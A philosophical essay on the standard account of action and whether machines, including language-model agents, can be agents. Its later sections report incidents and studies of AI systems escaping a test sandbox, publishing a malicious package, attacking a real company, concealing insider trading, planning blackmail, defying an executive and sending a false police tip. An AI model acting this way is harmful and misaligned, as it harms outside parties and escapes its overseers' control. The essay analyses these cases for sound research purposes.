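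The program would also need practical knowledge of what it was doing. When it outputs a line describing the customer file as old and due for deletion, that line might be like the detective's record, which fits the behaviour but has no part in organising it. For an Anscombean, the line has to help organise the behaviour, as the shopper's list does. If the program then deleted the wrong file, it should treat the deletion as the mistake and try to restore the file, not revise its account of what it had meant to do. Researchers have begun to test whether models can tell what they intended. Reading its own earlier output before each step wouldn't count against the program, since the shopper reads his list too. But the shopper reads it to find out what to buy next, whereas the detective would read it as evidence of what the shopper was doing.

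## From 2004: the account is used to decide whether machines are agents

The disputes about causes, representations and activity had little effect on the debate about whether computers can be moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, remark that the leading philosophers of moral agency and responsibility are mostly absent from it. Writers on computer ethics wrote most of the contributions. Some of them were concerned that when a program does harm, there may be no person who clearly did it, because teams write software, build it partly from components of uncertain origin, and keep changing it after release. Many of these writers used some form of the standard account as a test that a machine would have to pass. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author J. W. Sanders thought it was the wrong test, because it depends on whether the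 machine has mental states.

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which we consider it. A level of abstraction is a chosen set of observable features. The owner of a car, a mechanic and an insurer, for instance, attend to different features of the same car. At a given level, something is an agent if it has three properties:

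- **Interactivity:** it and its environment act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Their most helpful example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes beads for the moves it made, and if it wins, the operator adds more, so that Menace eventually stops losing.

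Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace adapt. Someone who watches a long series can see it improve, so at that level it is an agent. But someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that the operator followed the same rules throughout and only the number of beads changed. At this level Menace does not adapt, so it is not an agent.

Similarly, a manager may see the language-model agent that deleted the customer file run into an error and change its approach. An engineer who can inspect everything may see only a fixed set of numbers, applied repeatedly to a growing record of the job. The program would be an agent at the manager's level but not at the engineer's. But a neuroscientist with a complete description of the clerk's brain might find only fixed laws and changing states, and at that level the clerk would not be an agent either.

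Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes agency a matter of opinion, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others. This is a reasonable defence of a method for describing systems, but it is less satisfying as an account of agency, since opening a matchbox changes what an observer knows about Menace without changing Menace itself.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a related objection by comparing the user's view of a program with the designer's. If a table controls the program's behaviour and the program can't modify that table, the designer can see that the program differs from a human agent, however adaptable it looks to a user. The paper concludes that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

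For Floridi and Sanders, a *moral* agent is an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, one human and one artificial. Both respond to information about patients, make decisions and revise their methods. One kills a patient and the other cures one. An observer who knows only this much can't tell which is the human, so Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

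Floridi and Sanders admit that blaming software would be ridiculous. In their terms, the artificial agent is accountable, because it is the source of the harm, but not responsible, because responsibility also requires the right intentional states. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog, for which saving lives is a game. People can't sensibly punish a harmful program, but they can modify, disconnect or delete it.

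This "mind-less morality" doesn't show that the standard account is wrong about action. Floridi and Sanders's three properties define an interesting class of systems, narrower than the class that includes acid and sunshine, and they probably distinguish the clerk from a failing disk. But they don't distinguish deleting a file for a reason from deleting it for no reason, and that is the difference Anscombe and Davidson wanted to understand.

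### John, Jack and the intending to act

Johnson replied that we shouldn't choose a level of abstraction that separates a machine from the people who design and use it. She kept the five traditional conditions for action and granted that computers meet four of them. A computer produces outward events, such as a change of pixels on a screen. Its internal states cause these events and are rationally directed at producing them. The events have further effects, which can harm somebody, for example if a signal turns off a life-support machine.

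These concessions are large because much of the debate over the standard theory has been about whether inner states cause behaviour and whether they do so in the right way. Johnson grants computers something close to both. She denies only that their internal states are mental and that any of them is an "intending to act".

Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both believe she is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun at hand. John picks it up and shoots, while Jack does nothing. According to Johnson, the difference is that John freely chose to form an intending to act. She admits that this "mysterious, non-deterministic" side of human behaviour is hard to understand, but she thinks morality and accountability make no sense without it.

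Johnson is right that beliefs and desires don't settle what a person will do. Bratman treated intentions as separate states partly for this reason, and Davidson noticed that people can fail to put a desire and a belief together. But we can explain the difference between John and Jack without freedom of this kind. John may have a quicker temper, or Jack may have resolved years ago never to touch a gun.

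Johnson could ask us to suppose that the men are alike in every respect up to the moment of choice, including these. But then nothing about John explains why he formed the intention and Jack didn't. The difference looks like luck, and it is hard to see how luck could make the shooting more truly John's own action.

Tollon objects that Johnson relies on libertarianism about free will. This is the view (unrelated to the political one) that people have free will, but could not have it if earlier events determined everything they do. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think that a choice can be both determined and free. Davidson was a compatibilist too, since he took the freedom to act to be a causal power. Someone can therefore accept every clause of the standard theory and still reject Johnson's explanation of what an intending to act is.

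Some computer systems are arguably non-deterministic, and Johnson considers whether this might make them free. She replies that we have "no way of knowing" whether they are non-deterministic in the way that matters morally. If we can't know this, she should conclude that we can't tell whether computers are moral agents, but she concludes that they never can be.

Tollon also calls Johnson's argument circular. He reads her as saying that computers can't be moral agents because they can't perform moral actions, and that they can't perform moral actions because they aren't moral agents. This is unfair to Johnson, who bases her first condition on a separate claim, that accountability requires freedom. The problem with this claim is that it depends on a disputed theory of freedom.

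### Where a program's purposes come from

Johnson's second argument doesn't depend on free will. Suppose a landmine kills a child who steps on it years after a war. No soldier or engineer intended to kill that child, but it would be a mistake to treat the explosion like a rockfall, because people designed the mine to explode under pressure and other people buried it there. Johnson thinks that designer, artefact and user act together in such cases. She extends this to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and gets better at it with practice. The designer may not know how the program now works, but the designer gave it the ability to learn.

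This is a good reason not to let designers and users blame their machines, but not a good reason to deny that a machine acts. If a manager tells the clerk to delete old files, the manager shares responsibility for the deletion, but the clerk still deletes them intentionally. People also get their capacity to learn, and many of their goals, from evolution, parents and schools. The standard theory requires that an agent's own states cause its behaviour, but doesn't specify how the agent must have acquired them.

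The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker had given an older argument that computers can't act. As *Machine Intentions* reconstructs it, a true agent must be able to form intentions. Forming an intention means thinking, with endorsement, something like "I shall do A", and only a being with a first-person perspective can think this. Machines have no such perspective, so they can't act. *Machine Intentions* points out that Baker needs a reason that applies to every possible machine if she is to rule out machine agency in principle.

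A language-model agent readily outputs sentences that begin "I will", so Baker's argument would have to show that this "I" doesn't express a first-person perspective. Her second premise is also open to dispute. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) mentions Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that action doesn't require first-personal states.

### Himma and the need for consciousness

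Himma doesn't think being manufactured counts against a machine's being an agent. He calls people and dogs natural agents because they exist as a result of biological reproduction, and he allows that highly sophisticated computers might be artificial agents. Like any other agent, they would need intentional states.

Himma also explains his two further conditions for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. People choose freely only if they are the direct cause of what they do. A man doesn't freely choose what he does after somebody injects him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. To know right from wrong, people must see which facts make a moral rule relevant, understand concepts such as "wrong", grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to deserve it, and apply them correctly in clear cases.

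Himma admits that neither condition mentions consciousness, but he argues that both presuppose it. He restricts praise and blame to conscious beings because he thinks only they can feel things like pride and shame. He concludes that whether there can be artificial moral agents depends on whether machines can be conscious.

The conditions give this conclusion little support. A system that feels nothing might still be able to recognise that a loaded gun makes a rule against harming people relevant. The drug example doesn't help either, since the man is conscious of his rage but has lost the power to resist it.

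The argument from pride and shame is better, but it concerns what makes blame appropriate, not what makes something an action. If the clerk were incapable of shame, reproaching them for deleting the customer's file might be pointless, but they would still have deleted it on purpose.

### Reasons of the computer's own

Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, stays much closer to Davidson. He had worked with Johnson on earlier papers but came to disagree with her about whether computers could be moral agents. On his definition, *A* is a moral agent if and only if *A* acts from its own reasons and thereby harms or benefits a moral patient, a being whose harm is morally significant. *A*'s reasons consist of intentional states that cause its behaviour.

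Powers illustrates this with a man called Smith, who wants to kill Jones, has beliefs about where the weapon is and how hard to hit, and brings the weapon down on Jones's head. If Smith had tripped while carrying it, Jones might still have died, but Smith's desire and beliefs would not explain why. Powers then imagines a computer with one state representing Jones's location, another representing that Jones is to be killed, and a third that is a command to use lethal force. We would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states caused it to kill Jones in the course of its normal operation, but not if an electrical surge happened to switch the same circuits.

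The surge plays the same role in this example as the climber's nerves did in Davidson's. Powers shows that the problem of deviant causal chains arises for computers in much the same form, though he doesn't solve it. He also shows that the ordinary verdicts don't depend on whether the agent is biological.

The difficulty for Powers is to show that the representations are the computer's own. Every designed object is in a sense about something, as a well-made shovel handle reflects the size of the human hand. Powers calls this external intentionality, and includes the meaning of written sentences in it. Agency requires internal intentionality, which belongs to the system itself. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer can't have it. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese produces good answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle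 thought computers likewise manipulate symbols that only people understand.

Powers replies that looking for reasons among a computer's circuits is as mistaken as looking for them among a person's neurons. If a scanner showed a man exactly which parts of his brain were active when he behaved strangely, he still wouldn't have learned his reasons, because reasons belong to a different level of explanation. This is a good answer to the objection that a computer contains only electricity, but it doesn't show that a computer has any states at the higher level.

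Powers then asks what evidence anyone could have that a computer's states are *not* meaningful to it, and says he can think of none. But he has rejected Dennett's approach, on which successful prediction would be enough, so he needs evidence that the states are meaningful to the computer, and a lack of evidence against this is not enough. Dennett could explain Powers's examples, a self-steering vehicle and a chess program taken from Herbert Simon, equally well.

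Powers also denies that a moral agent must be conscious. He argues that a book contains intentional content without being conscious, so such content can't require consciousness. This argument fails by his own standards, because a book has only external intentionality, and the internal kind might still require consciousness. He can instead rely on the standard theory, which has no consciousness requirement.

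For Powers, then, a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. It might have its own reasons for harming someone even if no one could wrong it.

### Tollon's case against the account

Tollon's complaint of 2019 about unwarranted assumptions, even about people, is aimed at what he calls the standard account. He takes it from Himma and reads it roughly as follows:

1. An agent must have mental states about something, and these distinguish its actions from things that merely happen in it.
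2. The states must be phenomenally conscious, because a reason that the agent couldn't grasp from the inside would not be the agent's reason.
3. Only carbon-based beings are conscious in this way.
4. So only carbon-based beings are agents.

Tollon calls this the "Carbonist" account and offers four considerations against it. The first uses the example of a bee pollinating a flower. Tollon counts the bee as an agent, whether or not it has any experiences, because it plays a causal role in pollination.

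A causal role is not enough, since the wind also pollinates flowers. Nor does the bee seem to be *trying* to pollinate anything, because pollen sticks to it while it feeds. If it gathers nectar intentionally, then by Davidson's test pollination is something it does, though unintentionally, just as the man with the light switch unintentionally alerted the burglar. If it does nothing intentionally, it is an agent of pollination only in the sense that the wind is. Someone who thinks the bee is more of an agent than the wind can appeal to a minimal kind of agency, like that of bacteria, but needs more than the bee's causal role to support this.

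Tollon's second consideration is skilled coping, such as riding a bicycle without deliberating. This is a good objection to the view that each action needs a conscious thought behind it. Himma could still defend the weaker claim that only beings *capable* of consciousness can act, since every skilled cyclist is conscious of something.

The third concerns how we find out which mental states a person has. Tollon suggests that we have identified them correctly when we can use them to predict what the person does. From what the clerk wants and believes, we can predict that the clerk will delete the file, and adding that the clerk's desire has a certain feel won't improve the prediction. Someone who makes consciousness a condition of all agency therefore needs a further reason for it. Tollon goes further and says that we can explain some human agency without appealing to internal mental states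 at all. That doesn't follow, because successful prediction may be good evidence that a belief exists without being what makes it exist, as Block's machine with its stored conversations suggests.

Tollon's fourth and most important consideration is the problem of other minds. We can't observe other people's intentions directly, so we infer them from behaviour and from our own case. He argues that if moral agency required internal mental states, we could never establish that other people were moral agents. He makes the same objection to such accounts in *Do others mind?* and recommends observable criteria. Floridi and Sanders had already given much the same reason for leaving mental states out.

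This confuses what a person must have to be an agent with how others can know that the person has it. The law commonly treats a killing as murder only if the killer had a certain state of mind. A jury can't observe that state, but the law still requires it, and the jury can often infer it from what the accused did and said. Tollon is right that we can't be certain about other people's minds, but a person can meet the requirements for agency without anyone being certain of it.

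Powers drew a better conclusion from the same problem. He kept the requirement of internal states and argued that we shouldn't demand direct proof of them from computers when we don't demand it from people. But the evidence may be stronger for people. Other people have bodies and brains like ours, so it is safer to reason from our own case to theirs than to a program's.

Tollon's arguments are therefore much stronger against a consciousness requirement than against the standard theory. Only one of his four considerations, skilled coping, bears directly on the disputed assumptions the theory makes about people, and the theory's defenders have a fair reply to it.

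The Carbonist label is also misleading, because Himma's account excludes things that aren't conscious, whatever they are made of. Behdadi and Munthe note that he thinks machines could be conscious if they were sophisticated enough and similar enough to human beings. Tollon partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that the account might one day admit an artificial system functionally equivalent to a human being.

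In place of the Carbonist account, Tollon begins with three kinds of agency from Johnson and Merel Noorman. Some artefacts, such as search engines, contribute to what people do. Others, such as the trading software that now does the work of a stockbroker, act on people's behalf. The third kind is autonomous agency, but "autonomous" can mean either working without human control or choosing freely. Johnson and Noorman reserve free choice for people, and hold that a traffic light and an officer directing traffic differ morally even when they do the same job. Tollon rejects this and prefers a functional account close to that of Floridi and Sanders, though he later came to see agency as something we ascribe.

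The language-model agent acts for the manager who gave it the job. This doesn't settle whether it has intentions of its own, because lawyers act for clients and still have their own intentions.

### A robot that feels nothing

Semler makes a more careful case against the consciousness requirement, arguing that philosophers could help engineers build a robot that is a moral agent even if they could give it any sophisticated capacity except consciousness. The robot would need to be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and none of these requires phenomenal consciousness.

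Semler starts from the standard theory and argues that the mental states it mentions don't have to be felt. In Semler's examples, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport when she travels to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to have this belief. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of longing. When Ambre intends to raise her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but the intention doesn't feel like anything. Semler does think that moral agents need access consciousness, which means that the contents of their mental states are available for memory and reasoning, but a robot could have that without having any experiences.

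These examples don't quite establish Semler's conclusion that a being with no experiences at all could act, because Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious people. A state without any feeling might count as a belief only in a creature that has feelings at other times.

Semler's better argument is that none of the most popular theories of belief implies that a believer must be conscious. Some identify beliefs with representations, some with patterns of behaviour, and some with states that have the right causes and effects. Theories that tie desire to pleasure are an exception, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire *causes* pleasure, the desire and the pleasure are two different things. Anyone who still thinks an agent must be conscious has to argue for a different theory of belief or desire, and can't just appeal to the standard account of agency.

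For Semler, the robot would still need moral concepts to be a moral agent. Toddlers act, but he denies that they are moral agents because they lack these concepts. Having a concept may also take more than using a word correctly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary, for example, should also be able to think that cats are cute. Semler doesn't claim that existing AI systems have concepts in this demanding sense.

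### Asking how to treat machines instead

Behdadi and Munthe want to set such questions aside. They think that participants in the debate use key terms so differently that it is often unclear whether they disagree, and that the dispute between the "standard" and functionalist views has little bearing on what anyone should do with a machine. They propose asking instead how far we *should* include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible.

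After the program deletes the customer's file, for example, the office has to decide who will explain the loss, who will pay for it, and whether the program should still be allowed to delete things. It can answer these questions without a theory of action, just as people made rules about dangerous dogs without first agreeing whether dogs have beliefs.

But some of our practices depend on what the machine is like. A manager can learn something by asking a clerk why a file is gone, because people can usually give the reason they acted on, even if they are sometimes wrong about it. If a program deleted the file, it will also produce an answer when asked. The manager should treat that answer as an explanation only if it is connected to what caused the delete command, and we can't settle whether it is by deciding how to treat machines.

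## 2021 to 2026: language-model agents measured against the account

Researchers can test the clauses of the standard theory more directly on a program than on a human being. They can restart the program from an earlier step, edit what it has read or alter its internal activity, and see whether it still issues the same command. A manager who doubts a clerk's explanation for a deletion can't return the clerk to the moment before it and change one thing.

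The programs have also become much more capable. In 2021 most language models did little more than continue a text, whereas by 2026 an agent built on one could work on a single task for a day or longer. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an exercise in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model found that one of the target's simulated users regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name in the public repository for Python software. It needed an account to do this, and an email address to open the account. Some attempts to get an address required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. After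 about 1,400 steps it published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anscombe could have described these steps as she described those of the man pumping water, with each step a way of achieving the next. The standard theory also requires that suitable inner states caused the steps in the right way.

### States that are about something

A state has to do more than vary with what it represents to be a belief, because even a fuel gauge does that. In an early experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could work out from the model's internal activity which pieces were on which squares. When they altered that activity to correspond to a different position, the model predicted moves that would be legal in the new position, so it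 was also using its representation of the board to produce its output.

Whether such states are beliefs depends on what else a belief requires. List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. He thinks that, on these definitions, we have good reasons to view many AI systems as having both. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that a language model's states are about anything for the model itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are in the same position, because they learn statistical relations between words without any contact with what the words refer to.

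The comparison with a thermometer doesn't fit some of the errors models make, because a faulty thermometer doesn't correct its reading when someone supplies evidence against it. In another of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In its written reasoning, the text that a model generates before each step, the model correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

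Keshet also describes training as if models only learned to predict text written by people. That is only the first stage, pretraining. Developers later train the model to act as an assistant, often by rewarding success at a task. An agent that deletes a file and then checks the disk also gets information from the disk, not just from text. None of this proves that its states mean anything *to it*, but Keshet gives no test for whether they do. Powers, who thought that computers could have such states, didn't have a test either.

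The evidence for particular desires is weaker. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the role of a trading system called Alpha, which had traded on a secret tip, then asked them whether non-public information had reached them. Adding that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns made the models favour concealment more. If this sentence had given them a desire for returns, it should have made them favour concealment less when concealment would forfeit the gains. In that case the effect shrank, from 12 percentage points to 3 for Gemma and from 9 to 4 for Qwen, but it didn't reverse. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did poorly on checks of whether they had registered the payoffs. If the result holds up, the added sentence may have made the models imitate a secretive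 trader more than it made them want money.

### Being settled on something

In 2025 Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line, which it went on to end with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The chosen word therefore shaped the words before it. This resembles Bratman's view that an intention raises the question of how to carry it out, although the model's plan lasted for only one line.

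Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues had proposed a formal definition of intention in 2024. In a simplified version, an agent that follows policy π intends outcome *X* if there is some alternative policy π′ for which:

- EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with *X* guaranteed)

*EU* is expected utility, the average value of the possible results, weighted by probability. The formula means that if *X* were going to happen anyway, the agent could do at least as well by doing something else. If somebody guaranteed the clerk more disk space, the clerk could leave the old files alone, so the clerk intends to free space. If somebody guaranteed only that the record of the complaint would be destroyed, the clerk would still have to delete something, so the clerk doesn't intend to destroy the record.

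This definition separates aims from side effects, and researchers can apply it to a model by observing its choices. But a system could satisfy it without being settled on a course of action, by working out the best option from scratch at every step.

A model's report that it has settled on something can also be false. Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Their answers to a later question about which option they had chosen were spread across all ten. The models couldn't have made different choices before that question, because every run had the same text up to then and therefore the same internal state. When the prompt itself specified the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Once a model had named an option of its own, its later preferences followed that option in about 99% of cases.

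In other situations, a model does seem to choose a topic in advance. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how models respond to open-ended prompts. Models trained further after pretraining had largely settled on a topic before they produced the first word, while models with only pretraining had not. When the researchers forced a response to begin on another topic, the further-trained models became less certain about what should come next.

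These findings are compatible. A model that would pick the same topic every time may just have a strong preference, and so have no tie to break. Bratman's holidaymaker likes Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally, and so has to break a tie. A language model can't do that silently, because every run is in the same state until it generates some text. It has to write "Daytona Beach" somewhere, perhaps in its reasoning, and it can be settled on going there only afterwards. This is an odd way to make a decision, but a person who writes decisions in a diary and relies on it later can still have intentions.

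Intentions also have to last. Mythos 5 kept trying to publish its package for more than 1,300 steps. Anthropic tested this persistence by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A person's intention should survive some distraction but give way to a good reason against it. The reminder gave the model such a reason, but it lost more than half its effect within three turns. The model's persistence therefore looks more like what Anthropic calls momentum than like commitment to a plan.

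*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), describes simulations in which models worked against the people they were supposed to serve. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports one in which Claude raised concerns with a company's leadership and a simulated chief executive rejected them. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Claude kept pursuing its goal after a direct rejection by the person in charge, which is better evidence of a lasting aim than Mythos 5's momentum, although the goal may still have come from training.

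### Having a reason and acting on it

Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July Anthropic accepted this as the explanation for the attack. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

Its researchers had meanwhile tested the explanation. They returned the model to the point just before it committed to publishing the package, and edited the preceding output so that the internet looked more clearly real. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took steps outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the edits. The belief that the internet was simulated would have made sense of the attack, just as a wish for soda would have made sense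 of Larry's trip to the barber, but the attack was just as likely when the model mostly stopped asserting that belief.

In a further test, a line of output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never continued by the same route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Information about its surroundings therefore did affect its behavior, but only when it was unambiguous. The results are consistent with an agent that stops only if it is certain the host is live, but also with a system whose remarks about a simulation were mostly a by-product of carrying on.

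Shkolnikov found that the models' answers in the trading scenario depended on whether Alpha's manager already knew about the secret tip. This cause looks more like a reason, because a false denial can mislead only someone who doesn't know the truth. When money played no part, Gemma favored concealment 33 percentage points more often if the manager was unaware, and Qwen 13 points more often. The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. The models responded to something that matters to a deceiver, but far less reliably than a competent deceiver would.

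Language models also have their own kind of deviant causal chain. A model scores each possible next word, and a separate procedure then picks one, usually with some randomness. Shkolnikov showed the two models records, such as an equipment log containing seven warnings, and asked questions such as whether there were more than five. The procedure sometimes picked the false answer when the model had scored the true one higher. In that case the output doesn't match the state that was supposed to produce it, so the model didn't lie, just as Powers's computer didn't kill anyone when an electrical surge switched its circuits.

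Keshet is therefore right that sampling is not choosing, but randomness often has little effect on which word comes next. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was about each next word, on a scale where zero is certainty and a fair coin toss scores about 0.69. The median was 0.02 for its own responses and 1.74 for ordinary web text. Randomness matters most when the options are nearly equally likely. In Schurger's model, chance similarly helps determine exactly when a person flicks a wrist.

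An inner state can also influence behaviour without being a reason for it. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that researchers found a pattern of activity in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "desperation" and that made blackmail and cheating more likely. Unlike the climber, whose nervous trembling followed no plan, the model drafted a plan that used a particular executive's affair. Desperation may have made that plan more likely without being the only thing that guided it.

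### Knowing what it meant to do

Anscombe's followers require agents to know what they are doing, which the four clauses of the standard theory do not. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first published in October 2025) tested whether models can tell what they intended.

The model read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind. The experimenters replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually said it was an accident. In other trials, they also inserted a pattern of activity for "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence. They obtained these patterns by recording the model's activity when asked about a word and subtracting its average activity for other words. With the pattern in place, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the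 planted word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind.

Inserting a pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, nor did inserting the right pattern after the planted word had appeared. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on rereading the conversation. This is some evidence against Keshet's claim that language models can't treat outputs as their own.

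But the model was wrong about what it had done, like Pears's gunman, who sincerely claims to have moved his finger when lightning moved it. The model is worse off in one way, because the experimenters had planted the apparent intention as well as the word. Its performance is closer to Paul's proposal that people infer what they are doing from their intentions than to the case of Anscombe's shopper, who doesn't discover his intention by checking whether an item matches something already in his head.

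In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that somebody might insert a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. Lindsey admits that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own states *as* its states, which his definition of introspection requires.

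Later work has reproduced the detection result in open models but has also made it look less like introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models detect that something is there before identifying it, and that wrong guesses about the concept appear earlier in their responses than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald, as summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), likewise found that models often detect an anomaly and then make up what it was. However, *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the probabilities of models that normally answered that they had noticed nothing, so models' answers can also understate what they detect.

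Asvin G. and Lindsey found that trained models treat their own text differently even when nobody asks about it. Five models each predicted the next word more confidently when reading their own responses than when reading another model's. The models could also report that somebody had written part of a response for them, but this relied on a different mechanism that became active only just before they had to answer. The unprompted recognition is therefore a better candidate than the report for the practical knowledge an Anscombean would look for.

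### Whose objective it is

Writers who look at this kind of evidence disagree mainly because they ask for different things.

| Writer | What an agent needs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| List | Beliefs and desires that explain its behaviour; free will also requires alternatives and control | AI systems can be agents, and could have free will |
| Keshet | States that mean something to the system, and actions it can take as its own commitments | Language models can't bear moral responsibility |
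| Shkolnikov | An objective of its own that actually organises its behaviour | No experiment on deception has yet shown this |

List's conditions for intentional agency are close to those of the standard theory. He borrows Dennett's method but not necessarily Dennett's view of what makes something an agent. List compares the method's evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that a person can drive but isn't the ability itself. Similarly, if beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well, that is evidence that the system has them. This makes his position vulnerable to results like those for Mythos 5, where an obvious explanation in terms of belief failed when researchers tested it. The remedy is to look for a better explanation, which may still mention beliefs and goals.

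Keshet's argument is about responsibility, so it belongs with the machine-ethics version. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't rule out a program deleting a file intentionally.

Shkolnikov cites Davidson for the view that an agent's reason must causally explain its behaviour, but adds that the objective must belong to the system and not come from the prompt or the training data. One experiment compared models that received only a goal and a motive for concealment with models that also received a tactic, presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Supplying the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the models without it had not simply worked out the same strategy for themselves.

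This is a good reason not to say that the models developed a deceptive strategy on their own. They could still have acted on one, because the standard theory doesn't restrict where an agent's goals and methods come from.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term fits the file-deleting program well but leaves open whether the program has intentions. Freire and colleagues also warn that improving a system's conversation may only strengthen people's tendency to see a mind where there isn't one. Experiments that change a system's inner states are therefore better evidence than its fluency.

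### Weights, instance or character

On the standard theory, an agent contributes nothing to an action beyond what its mental states contribute. It is usually obvious whose states these are when the agent is a person, but a language-model agent's states could belong to at least three things: the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training; one running instance, which applies those numbers to a particular text; or the character the text portrays, such as the helpful assistant called Claude.

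The weights are a poor candidate for having particular intentions. The same weights can run in thousands of instances at once, and one instance may delete a file while another restores it. If all these intentions belonged to the weights, the weights would constantly intend incompatible things. It makes more sense to ascribe lasting abilities and tendencies to them. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately, and those instances judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of steps. The weights could therefore support the right judgement, even though the instance that did the hacking rarely made it.

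On a view associated with Murray Shanahan, a language model is a simulator that can play many characters and doesn't identify with any of them. The assistant character would then have intentions only in the way that Macbeth has ambition. Asvin G. and Lindsey think that later training changes this. Trained models are much more certain of their next words when writing as the assistant than when predicting what a user will write. They are most certain in their default role, and less so when told to be a pirate or a scientist. The assistant therefore seems to be more than one role among many. But these are facts about how the model processes text, and a fictional character can't press a key unless something real carries out the action.

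That leaves the running instance together with its harness, the software that sends the model's commands to other programs, returns the results and prompts the model to continue. Shkolnikov argues that if an objective disappears without the harness, the model never had it. That may be true of the model alone, but the whole system could still have had the objective. Similarly, a clerk who would forget a task without a calendar can still intend to do it.

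The instance is the best candidate because the states that could cause a particular deletion are located there, but it isn't very unified. During long tasks, a shorter summary replaced the full text of Mythos 5's record, a process called "compaction". When researchers asked before the second compaction, the model almost never acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. Immediately afterwards, it did so about 40% of the time. Sudden changes in a person's beliefs don't normally have this kind of cause.

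### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the model as one of the company's small, fast models. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

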